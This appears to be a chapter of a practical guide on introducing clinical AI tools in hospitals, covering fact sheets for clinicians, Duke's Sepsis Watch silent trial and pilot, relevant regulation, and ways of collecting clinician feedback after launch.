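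*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then tried to write introductory materials that met these requests, and found that it often did not have the answers. Pathologists asked how the model handled certain difficult cases, such as damaged tissue, but nobody had labelled those cases in the data, so the team could not calculate the model's performance on them. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes the model made. The team eventually labelled the difficult cases, mainly to improve the model, and could then answer the pathologists' question. It also retuned the model to miss less cancer, because pathologists worried much more about missed tumours than about false alarms, which they could check themselves.

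Rewording a question also helped. When the team asked an engineer on another project what information a model used, the engineer answered "images and metadata". The team then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model did not have. The engineer explained that the model had no information about how the disease had progressed, which is far more useful to a doctor. Cai and colleagues recommend drafting such materials before the model is finished. Their own team did it late and had to redo some of its work.

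### Whether the information changes what clinicians do

Good information should lead to calibrated trust, meaning that clinicians rely on a tool to the extent that it is right in the case at hand. There is little evidence that information has this effect. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues wrote that their own sheet still needed rigorous testing, and noted that the "Drug Facts" boxes that inspired it had been tested in several randomised trials. Six years later, Mingels and colleagues described the sheet as not yet thoroughly tested. They also cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which users did not understand the sheet's performance table.

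Cai and colleagues had twenty pathologists grade prostate biopsies with and without an AI assistant, after reading slides about it. The team had found that accuracy figures alone did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, so the slides also gave specific advice. Pathologists tend to grade some of the mildest cancers (grade group 1) too severely, as grade group 2, and the model was good at telling the two apart. The slides therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1.

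Seventeen pathologists answered questions afterwards, and nine of them brought up this advice.

| Average grading accuracy | Mentioned the advice | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 78% | 72% |
| Without AI | 71% | 69% |

The difference was statistically significant only with AI, which suggests that the nine were not simply better pathologists. But they may have remembered the advice because they were more conscientious about the assistant in general. The team also thought of the comparison only after the study, and everyone had seen the slides, so there was no group without the information. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to receive different information, such as an AUC, a count of false alerts or a piece of advice, and measure how often they followed the tool when it was right and when it was wrong.

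Even if the advice worked, almost half of the participants did not bring it up, despite a weekly reminder. One said it was hard to absorb the material before seeing how the assistant worked, and another thought they should have reread it after a couple of weeks. At Duke, Sendak and colleagues found that clinicians may also have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted with experience. Hospitals should probably repeat the briefing once people have used the tool for a while.

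In their second paper, Mingels and colleagues question whether a lack of information is the main problem. They criticise their earlier study for assuming that clinicians would use AI safely if they knew more about it, when trust also depends on whether the tool is relevant to their work and whether the institution supports them. They are right that a fact sheet is not enough, but even a nurse with excellent support cannot judge an alert without knowing how often alerts are wrong.

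### Informing people and winning them over

People who introduce a tool want their colleagues to use it, and this can affect what they tell them about it. Nair, Svedberg and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare*, collected advice from 38 published cases and 69 interviews. According to this advice, communication before launch should arouse curiosity, create a sense of urgency and highlight the benefits. A hospital can follow this advice without telling clinicians that the tool may give false alerts.

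Duke's launch combined information and persuasion. In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and physicians who would have to work together. The lead statisticians and developers had little contact with front-line staff during this time. Clinicians who had helped design the tool promoted it to their peers as a home-grown solution to an important local problem. Nurses and doctors are more likely to listen to a colleague than to a statistician, so this probably helped adoption. But these clinicians were advocates for the tool, and only a statistician can answer some questions about how a model fails.

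The team also never used the term "artificial intelligence" in any communication or presentation. It called Sepsis Watch a "tool" to support physicians and nurses, because it wanted to respect physicians' authority over the care of their patients. There is a good case for this, since "artificial intelligence" describes very little of what a product does and could lead people to expect too much or to fear for their jobs. The Model Facts sheet also discloses the most important facts, which are that the score comes from a model and that it comes without an explanation.

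The emergency physicians did not see the Sepsis Watch screen, and the team's presentations to them concentrated on the nurse's role and the phone calls. Many did not know about the project in its first weeks. A physician could easily have assumed that a call reflected only the nurse's judgement, when it had started with an alert from a model whose high-risk alerts were mostly wrong. Sendak and colleagues ask how to inform users when it is not obvious that a model was involved.

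A team can leave out the words "artificial intelligence" and still be candid enough if everyone who acts on the output knows that it comes from a computer model, how often the model is wrong and that it cannot give reasons. Avoiding the term to keep people from asking about these things would be misleading. Nothing in Duke's papers suggests that motive, but a hospital that copies the choice should make sure that physicians, and not only nurses, get these facts.

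UC Davis Health took the opposite approach with BioButton, a chest sensor. The hospital called the device "transformational", but before launch nurses got few clear answers about which patients it would cover and what to do with an alert. Both are basic items for a fact sheet. According to Melissa Beebe, the alerts flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often followed them up and found nothing. Better answers might have shown the hospital sooner that the sensor added little to its existing monitors, though they would not have made the sensor more useful.

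A vendor can also give a precise answer that is wrong. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a hallucination being something the AI makes up. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing but agreed in the settlement to explain how it defines and calculates such figures, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

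A buyer could have questioned the claim with simple statistics. To be 95% confident of a severe error rate below one in 100,000, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital can ask a vendor how many summaries it checked, who checked them and what counted as "severe".

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use, which are much like a Model Facts sheet. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also help users interpret the output. But the provider must give them only to the deployer, here the hospital, so a nurse depends on the hospital to pass them on, although the Act separately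 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system, and their representatives, before using it at work. This clearly applies to software that ranks nurses' performance. It is much less clear that employers must tell nurses about a sepsis alert, because the nurses are its users and the patient is its subject.

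Neither duty yet applies to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Until the duties apply, hospitals in the EU have to rely on medical-device law and their contracts for this information.

The United States has had a more detailed but narrower rule since January 2025. Companies that sell certified electronic health records must provide plain-language information about the predictive tools they supply with them, including the intended use, uses to avoid, training data, and measures of validity and fairness. The rule does not cover tools that a hospital builds for itself, like Sepsis Watch. It also requires access only for "a limited set of identified users", who may be IT staff or managers, so a nurse may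 never see the information. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation, so hospitals should check what still applies before relying on the rule.

Another American law gives developers a reason to explain their tools. It exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A score without reasons does not fit that condition well. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device.

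Without waiting for any of these laws, a hospital buying a tool can write the six items into the contract, ask for the expected number of false alerts per day on its own wards, and require a new sheet with every new version.

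## Testing the tool silently, then with a few users

Before launch, hospitals base what they tell staff about a tool mostly on tests with old records. Live data can differ from those records, and busy staff can use the tool in unexpected ways. A silent period tests the tool on live data, and a pilot with a few users tests how people work with it. Duke did both when it launched Sepsis Watch, and the launch is documented in detail, although mostly by the people who ran it.

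### Three months of silent running

Front-line doctors at Duke proposed the project in October 2015. It began the next April as a 12-month pilot, but took two and a half years to reach the emergency department. For the last three months before launch, the tool ran silently, receiving live data for the first time.

The team spent much of those months handling changes in data format, asking clinicians to check the results, and testing the whole chain from the patient's record to the nurse's screen. Tests on old records can miss problems in this chain. The Colorado Sun reports that nurses at UCHealth, a Colorado health system, were sometimes so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and typed them in at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of alerts. Someone testing a model on last year's records might never notice the delay, because by then all the readings are there.

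UCHealth began sending its sepsis alerts to a remote centre instead of to bedside staff. Duke had made a similar choice at the design stage. Because an earlier alert had worn out front-line staff, Duke gave the new screen to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients all over the hospital.

The team also had to choose a threshold, the score at which a patient counts as high-risk. It wanted a high positive predictive value and a manageable number of alerts, and agreed that one nurse should get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice there were about seven a day. The nurse also had to phone about roughly 14 patients a day who already met the criteria for sepsis, but the total still averaged less than one call an hour. The limit would have mattered only in unusually busy hours, so the positive predictive value probably influenced the choice of threshold more.

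Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, when the chart would usually show whether the patient had developed sepsis. Sendak and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 alerts were right. If 10 were, matching the model's 20%, the true share could still have been anywhere from about 11% to 33%. A review this small can reveal a very poor threshold, but it cannot confirm a precise figure. It also cannot find patients the tool missed. Finding them requires starting with the patients who developed sepsis and checking whether the tool flagged each one.

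During the silent test, clinical leaders still had accounts that let them watch live patients, and they were told to contact the treating team if anyone needed immediate action. This is clearly right, since nobody should watch a patient deteriorate to keep the data clean. A hospital that does the same should record each call, because it can change what happens to the patient and therefore whether the alert appears correct.

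The same problem becomes much bigger after launch. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Sendak and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to retraining the model. It also makes the silent period the best chance to measure accuracy.

Timing is also worth measuring during the silent test. The model's inputs include things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics, so an alert can be right but too late to help. Half of the patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department met the criteria within about two hours of arriving, which leaves little time for a warning. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic would show how often the alert came first.

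### Champions and meetings

In the four weeks before launch, the team met weekly with one or two leaders from each group involved: the rapid response nurses, the emergency nurses, the emergency physicians and the hospitalists, who care for admitted patients. Every Friday it sent an update on the week's progress and the next week's goals. The plan depended on phone calls between the rapid response nurses and the emergency physicians, two groups that had previously had little contact.

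In these weeks, clinicians known as clinical champions promoted the tool to their colleagues while the developers stayed in the background. Duke's champions had worked on the design for two years and had no formal IT role. Sendak and colleagues found that developers had to avoid even appearing to tell clinicians how to do their work. A physician can suggest to another physician that sepsis patients are getting antibiotics too late, but the same remark from a statistician could easily sound like an accusation.

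Champions also had the kind of evidence their colleagues wanted. Hospital leaders paid attention to numbers and trends, but front-line clinicians gave more weight to individual patients. The first four people with access during the silent period were clinical experts who had helped design the tool. They could get used to it on real patients before they had to train anyone else.

Stories about patients are easy to cherry-pick, though. Duke's team presented failures as well as successes at clinical meetings, which other hospitals should copy.

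The nurses trained in person. They first covered the need for better sepsis care and reviewed diagnosis and treatment, although they already knew the disease well. They then worked through the test version step by step and finished by discussing who was responsible for what.

### The launch and what feedback changed

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018, and the emergency department's medical director had told the physicians to expect calls from then on. The first user was a rapid response nurse who had helped design it. Only a small group of nurses used it at first. For two weeks, staff from the innovation team trained them one-on-one during their shifts.

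The nurses handed over the tablet at the end of each 12-hour shift. It had a link to a two-minute survey about the application and the workflow, and nurses could also email the team or speak up at regular meetings. After a month, the team took the first group's feedback to the governance committee, which had to approve every change.

| | At launch | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the nurse phones to get treatment finished | The charge nurse at intake, who passes the message on | The patient's bedside nurse |
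| Finding the right physician | A list of phone numbers | A clearer list, and the record names whom to call first |
| Comments on a patient | 80 characters, only when moving the patient between lists | 200 characters, at any time |
| Treatments on the screen | Completed | Ordered and completed |

The first and last changes deal with the same problem. Before launch, 90% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 62% got antibiotics in that time. If the screen shows only completed treatments, the nurse cannot tell whether the physician still has to order the antibiotic or the bedside nurse still has to give it, and so does not know which of them to call.

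The changes to comments and treatments came with the second version of the interface in January 2019, or in February according to one of the pilot's leaders. By then the nurses were using a standard paper form alongside the tablet. The team moved some of the form's functions into the application without trying to abolish the form. Workarounds like this are useful feedback because they show what a tool is missing even if nobody fills in a survey. At some point the team also removed a "snooze" function that hid a patient for 12 hours, so that every patient stayed visible.

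None of the changes that Sendak and colleagues describe affected the model or its threshold. Nurses could get a phone call redirected within weeks, but there is no sign that they had the same influence over the number of false alerts.

The project took about 8,000 staff hours, roughly what four people work in a year, not counting the time of the students and clinical fellows who helped. An earlier project to introduce a much simpler model had cost an estimated $220,000, and Sepsis Watch took far more effort. Some of the work went into infrastructure that Duke now uses for other tools. A hospital that buys a finished product avoids much of this work, but it still needs meetings and training, and the Duke papers do not give a separate figure for those.

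### What happened to patients

It is unclear whether Sepsis Watch saved lives. Duke registered a trial before launch, with timely treatment as the main outcome and deaths, intensive care and length of stay as secondary ones. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registration, lists 32,003 patients and no control group. The trial ended in July 2019, according to BiotechHunter's copy. Duke does not appear to have published the results.

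The team considered randomising patients but decided against it, partly because a small group of intensively trained nurses might have changed how they treated the control patients too. It chose to compare patients before and after launch, and suggested a later trial that would randomise whole sites.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* reports that compliance with the three-hour bundle, a set of treatments that patients should get within three hours, doubled during the pilot compared with the previous two years. This figure comes from the national quality programme, for which hospitals check a random sample of charts each quarter. It cannot be the measure in the team's own paper, where 51% of patients already got all three treatments on time before launch, because doubling that would exceed 100%. The increase may well reflect a real improvement, but *Sepsis Watch™*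 doesn't give the starting rate or the number of charts. The hospital was also training staff, phoning about individual patients and sending out weekly reports, all of which could have improved treatment even if the model was inaccurate.

HIMSS, a health technology organisation, claims that Sepsis Watch reduced deaths from sepsis by 31%. It gives no dates, comparison group or method, and the claim appears on a page promoting its own scheme for rating hospitals' record systems. Death rates can also fall because staff recognise more mild cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die one year. The next year's figures are the same, except that staff also identify 300 patients with mild sepsis, 6 of whom die. The death rate falls from 10% to about 8%, although nobody's life has been saved.

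Published reviews can add to the confusion. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* cites the 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures as improvements from Sepsis Watch, but says in the same sentence that they predate the launch. Anyone who sees these percentages in a sales presentation should ask for the post-launch figures.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, later tested the model on 205,005 visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, about as good as at Duke. This result is valuable because many models do worse at new sites, but it does not show that patients did better. Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said in STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to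 Predict Sepsis* (2025) that the effects of early alerts on clinical decisions, antibiotics and outcomes are "still the essential missing questions".

Studies of other sepsis alerts are somewhat encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. All nine papers on patient outcomes in *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* reported fewer deaths, but only one research group had adjusted for differences between patients treated before and after the tool was introduced. It would be surprising if every tool worked, so part of the apparent benefit may come from weak comparisons and from hospitals not publishing their failures.

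Duke had planned to extend the tool to its two community hospitals if the pilot succeeded, and did so in June 2019, a month after the pilot ended and before the trial was complete. A year later, Sendak and colleagues were still analysing the clinical effects, so Duke evidently judged the pilot a success on other grounds, perhaps the treatment figures and how smoothly the tool ran.

### A visible test in Singapore

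A clinic in Singapore tested its tool differently, by showing doctors the AI's results while radiologists reported as usual, so the doctors did not yet have to rely on it. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors there about the tool, which sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. If the tool classifies an X-ray as normal, the doctor can act on that result straight away, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. Abnormal X-rays go to the front of the radiologist's queue.

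The doctors appreciated this stepwise start. One said that a tool needs time to prove itself "to the people who are using it". A fully silent trial gives developers and managers evidence but gives most users no experience with the tool, so a hospital could reasonably run a silent trial first and then show the output to a few users. Seeing the output can influence those users, though, even if the official workflow stays the same.

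Some of the doctors also felt the rollout was largely top-down. One said that in their culture people do what "higher ups" tell them and nobody asks why, and suggested letting doctors give their views before implementation. Others did not see what the tool was for, because they thought waiting an hour and a half for a report was acceptable. At Duke, front-line doctors had proposed the project, so doctors there were less likely to ask what it was for.

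The institution's support also made the tool more credible to several doctors, who assumed that somebody had checked its safety. Knowing that a radiologist would still read every X-ray reassured them too. The study may understate criticism, because it included only doctors who had used the tool at least once, and a doctor interviewed them at their workplace. A colleague overseeing the rollout sat in on two of the early sessions, then stopped attending so that people would speak more freely.

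The clinic's figures also show why it is worth comparing live results with earlier tests. The clinic had lowered the tool's threshold so that it would miss less disease. In local validation, the tool caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones, and 76.7% of the X-rays it flagged were abnormal. These figures imply that about half of the test X-rays were abnormal and that the tool flagged about 61% of the test set. In about ten weeks of live use, it flagged 70% of 587 X-rays. Either the clinic's patients had more disease than the test set or the tool was raising more false alarms, and the radiologists' reports could show which. Doctors complained that the tool "overcalled" abnormalities.

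### How long to run silently, and who goes first

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced a review of such trials. The reviewers found that hospitals ran them very differently. Some trials focused on measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

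The number of cases is a better guide than the number of months. With seven high-risk patients a day, Duke could collect 50 alerts in about a week, so it presumably needed the three months more for getting the data and workflow right. A tool that gives one alert a week would need almost a year to reach 50. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions, or about six a day. If the developer changes the model during the silent run, a hospital should restart the count, because the earlier cases tested a different tool.

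Starting with people who helped to design the tool, as Duke did, is useful because they know what it is supposed to do, notice quickly when it does something else, and know whom to tell. But because they know the tool so well, they cannot show whether an ordinary nurse will understand it at 4 a.m. The second group should therefore include people who had no part in the design, preferably including a sceptic or two. At least some of them should use the tool without a member of the project team beside them, since that help will not last.

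### What would stop the launch

Before the silent period starts, a hospital should decide what result would delay or cancel the launch. By the end, people will have spent months on the tool and will find reasons to go ahead. Duke's team discussed switching Sepsis Watch off if it missed its targets, but its papers do not include those targets.

The governance committee was not well placed to decide whether Duke should keep the tool. That decision was not among its four goals, which were to promote use of the tool, provide training and communication, develop reports on patient numbers and treatment, and plan for keeping the tool after the pilot. A committee whose job is to promote a tool will also find it awkward to end it. The outside safety board was better suited to the decision, though the papers do not describe its powers. Duke is probably not unusual. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*,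 a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, found little direct evidence of how they retire models.

Useful limits are specific. A hospital that expects 20% of alerts to be right could agree to postpone the launch if a review of 50 alerts finds four or fewer correct. If the 20% figure were accurate, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time. The hospital could also set a maximum number of alerts per nurse in the busiest hour and a maximum time the data feed can fail unnoticed. Someone outside the project should have the authority to act on these limits.

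### Telling a quiet pilot from a successful one

Duke describes its launch as smooth, and the nurses used the tool throughout the pilot. It was available 99.34% of the time, which means it was unavailable for about 29 hours in six months. Once, the data stopped updating. A nurse who sees no new patients on the screen may find it hard to tell whether the department is calm or the feed has failed.

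| What the hospital sees | What may be behind it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few alerts | The data feed has failed, or the tool misses patients | Whether patients with the disease got an alert |
| Few complaints | Staff ignore the tool or don't know where to report problems | How often staff use it, and what non-users say |
| Clinicians usually agree with the tool | They rely on it too much | How often they agree when it is wrong |
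| Treatment improves | Staff are paying more attention to the disease anyway | The same figures where the tool is not in use |

Agreement between users and the model is particularly easy to misread. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that users who follow a model closely may be relying on it appropriately or too much. The paper recommends testing whether the whole workflow improves outcomes, ideally with randomisation.

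Duke's weekly reports measured timely treatment only among patients whom a physician had already confirmed as needing treatment for sepsis. Suppose ten patients have sepsis, physicians confirm six, and all six get their antibiotics on time. The report would show 100%, although the other four may have gone untreated. If the report instead listed every patient who turned out to have sepsis, whether or not anyone acted on an alert, the committee would see a figure of 60% and could review the other four charts.

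## Collecting feedback once the tool is in routine use

Duke's team worked alongside the first users of Sepsis Watch and could hear about problems as they came up, but no hospital can do that for every tool on every ward for years. Once a tool is in routine use, the hospital and the developer depend on what clinicians choose to tell them and on what they go looking for themselves. They have eight main channels:

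| Channel | What it catches | Cost to the clinician | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Sudden faults that affect many people | One click | Most users, and the reason for the rating |
| Free-text comments | What went wrong, in the user's words | Some typing | Busy users, and anyone who found the output good enough |
| Reasons typed when overriding an alert | Alerts about the wrong patient or to the wrong person | A few words | Patients the tool missed, and clinicians who followed a bad alert |
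| Safety incident reports | Harm and near misses that staff recognise | A form, and perhaps worry about blame | Nuisances, unnoticed errors and frightened staff |
| Meetings | Problems that several people share | Time away from patients | Night staff, and people who keep quiet in front of their boss |
| Ward visits | Workarounds, and complaints nobody wrote down | A short conversation | Wards and shifts that nobody visits |
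| Usage logs | Who has stopped using the tool, and when | None | Their reasons |
| Sampled expert review | Errors that users did not notice or report | None, but reviewers need hours | Anything missing from the record |

### Ratings, and who gives them

Clinicians rarely rate an AI tool's answers, even when a rating takes one click. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that runs on a language model inside the patient record. Clinicians use it mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. They can rate each answer, pick a reason from a list and add a comment. The hospital tried the assistant with volunteers for a month and then opened it to everyone.

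| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | About five months |
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 (25 positive, 22 negative) | 190 (90 positive, 100 negative) |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

Monthly ratings fell from 47 during the pilot to about 37 afterwards, while monthly conversations rose about sixfold. The hospital collected more ratings in total after the pilot only because it counted them for longer. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot volunteers were keener than most users and behaved differently because they knew about the study. Even the volunteers left most answers unrated. They were busy, rating was optional, and they had little reason to rate an answer that was merely good enough.

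People are more likely to rate an answer that is strikingly good or strikingly wrong, so nobody can infer from these ratings how good the unrated 99% of answers were. The almost even split between positive and negative ratings therefore does not mean that half of the answers were bad.

A rating without a comment is also hard to use, and 29 of the 47 ratings in the pilot had none. Physicians added comments to five of their positive ratings, and at least two of these comments contradicted the rating by describing mistakes. One physician wrote that the assistant had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on, but a dashboard that counted only ratings would have recorded this answer as a success.

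A few people can also dominate the feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined comments on a tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients, and found that 415 of 470 physicians sent no comments, while one sent 151. A whole group of comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. A developer who only counted complaints might have concluded that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine. In another hospital system, only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback, and *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) warns that they may differ from the rest. It suggests asking the groups that respond least why they don't respond more.

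Feedback from a few people can be enough to find a fault. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that developers found recurring problems in 107 comments. Ratings are particularly useful for detecting a sudden breakdown. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe an alert about a drug interaction before anaesthesia. Someone had changed its settings to take a screenshot, and the change accidentally went live, so the alert appeared for every adult patient. Within minutes of the clinics opening, users were clicking the frowning face on the alert and typing complaints. The team fixed the fault within four hours. Complaints also went to the help desk, but those took longer to reach the people who could fix it.

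### Angry comments as evidence

When clinicians decide not to follow an alert, many systems let them type a reason for the override. Hospitals usually keep these reasons for audits, and often nobody reads them. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some comments were furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then investigated whether the angry clinicians were right.

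Over almost two years, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. For each of those 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. Sixty-two of the rules were broken, meaning that they had fired at least once when, by their own logic, they should not have. Another 13 worked as designed but did not account for something important in the chart.

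One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another wrote "you are stupid". The rule missed carvedilol, a beta blocker, because the software had filed it under a drug class that the rule did not check. Another rule told clinicians to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used it only as eye drops.

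Aaron and colleagues then tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. Since 75 of the 120 rules had some fault, picking 20 at random would find 12 or 13 faulty ones.

| How they ranked the rules | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier picked out | 17 |

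The tone of the comments was a good guide, but their number was useless. A list of angry words is also much easier to set up than a classifier, which somebody has to train on hand-sorted comments. The hospital eventually decided to read every comment. The team that maintains the alerts gets a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the angry ones highlighted.

This takes a lot of staff time. Partners is now called Mass General Brigham, and Rubins and colleagues report that its team spends about an hour each working day on override comments, plus half an hour checking charts when necessary. They also compared this channel with rating faces on the same alerts:

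| At Mass General Brigham, 2019 to 2022 | Comments left through the rating faces | Override comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,033 | 393,444 |
| People who wrote them | 1,128 | 35,832 |

Override comments come from far more people because clinicians type them as part of their work. But many only explain a decision (for example, "Patient discharging today") and are not about the alert. Comments left with the face ratings were fewer but more often pointed to something that needed fixing. Ratings without comments did not help, because the team could not tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole record system.

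Some users typed their passwords into the box for explaining why they overrode an alert, and others left messages there for colleagues who would never see them. For example, when an alert warned that a patient booked for an MRI scan had a metal implant, a clinician might write "please discuss with patient", but the radiology staff did not receive the comment. A hospital that collects override reasons should state next to the box who will and will not read them.

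Language models can reduce the amount of feedback that staff have to read. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville collected 85,886 comments in a year from users who overrode alerts. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, now several generations old, summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's summaries about as clear and accurate as those of two physicians, and more complete. A summary of common reasons can still leave out a comment that describes a dangerous fault, so someone should also search for such comments.

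Some hospitals will not get useful comments. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians filled in the reason box for fewer than 0.5% of the medication alerts they overrode, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Making the box compulsory would probably produce more meaningless entries.

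Choosing a reason from a list is quicker for clinicians than typing a comment, but less informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. The reasons they chose most often were plans, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. Some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation or thought another doctor should decide, but they said so only in the 98 typed comments.

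These findings may not apply as well to AI, because the Boston and Nashville alerts followed fixed rules and Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models. When a rule-based alert wrongly states that a patient is not taking a beta blocker, a single comment exposes a fault that someone can fix. Duke expected most of its high-risk sepsis alerts to be wrong, so developers learn nothing new from one comment that a patient is not septic, but they would learn a lot from thirty such comments about patients who have just had surgery. Hospitals using a predictive tool should therefore group comments by ward and type of patient before deciding what needs attention.

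Override comments have another limit with any kind of alert. If a tool fails to flag a patient, there is nothing to override.

### Why clinicians keep problems to themselves

Staff file few safety incident reports, even though these reports are supposed to catch the most serious problems. Macquarie University reports that in a study of two Australian hospitals by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, 10.2% of drug administrations involved an error that could have harmed the patient. Staff reported none of these errors to the incident system.

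Staff sometimes do not think of an event as something to report. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals had failed to record half of the harm cases it traced among hospitalized Medicare patients. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

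Underreporting is likely to be worse for AI tools, because their most common fault may be that they don't help. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) gives the example of emergency doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. They probably wouldn't report this as a malfunction, because people seldom think of poor usability as something to report. Nothing would prompt them to tell anyone, apart from the legal duties that apply to some serious incidents.

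Even when clinicians recognise a risk, many tell only the people around them. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, surveyed Swiss physicians about electronic records. They asked the 398 who had recently seen a record-related safety incident whom they had told, and respondents could give more than one answer:

| Whom they told | Share |
|---|---|
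| Colleagues | 41.0% |
| Supervisors | 34.7% |
| The incident reporting system | 32.2% |
| The IT department or vendor | 25.6% |
| Nobody | 17.6% |

Half of the physicians who completed the survey had not used any formal feedback channel. The share among all physicians invited could be higher, because fewer than one in ten responded and those who did may care more than most about problems with the software.

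These figures support holding meetings and ward visits, since staff may tell a developer in person what they have told only each other. It helps to ask about the tool rather than the person's own mistakes. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* found that hospital staff who were asked about the benefits and drawbacks of their prescribing system described errors that "could" happen and near misses by other people. The interviews took less work than a review of records and turned up the same types of error, but they could not show how common each type was. Visitors also need to come at night and at weekends, and supervisors should stay out of some meetings.

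Lack of time and fear of blame keep people from reporting problems. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses* (2026) attributes under-reporting among nurses to workload, a blame culture and limited feedback on their reports. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use* (2025), health professionals agreed that they should report faults in AI tools, but some said the process had to be simple because they had so little time. Hospitals can make reporting quicker. In the alerts that Rubins and colleagues studied, the feedback link automatically recorded the alert and the patient, so the clinician only had to describe the problem.

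Fear of reporting is harder to remove, and AI adds to it. A doctor who reports that an assistant gave dangerous advice may also have to admit to following it. A nurse who reports that a tool missed a patient's deterioration may be asked why she did not notice it herself. The people who process incident reports are often unit managers, according to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), so a named report can go straight to the reporter's boss.

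Anonymous reporting reduces this fear, but nobody can ask the reporter a question or tell them what happened next. At a small community hospital, one user complained that an alert about assigning patients to a "primary team" was unhelpful. Because the complaint came with a name, Rubins and colleagues could contact the user, who explained that the hospital was too small to have such teams. The alert had been firing for every patient there, and Rubins's team switched it off.

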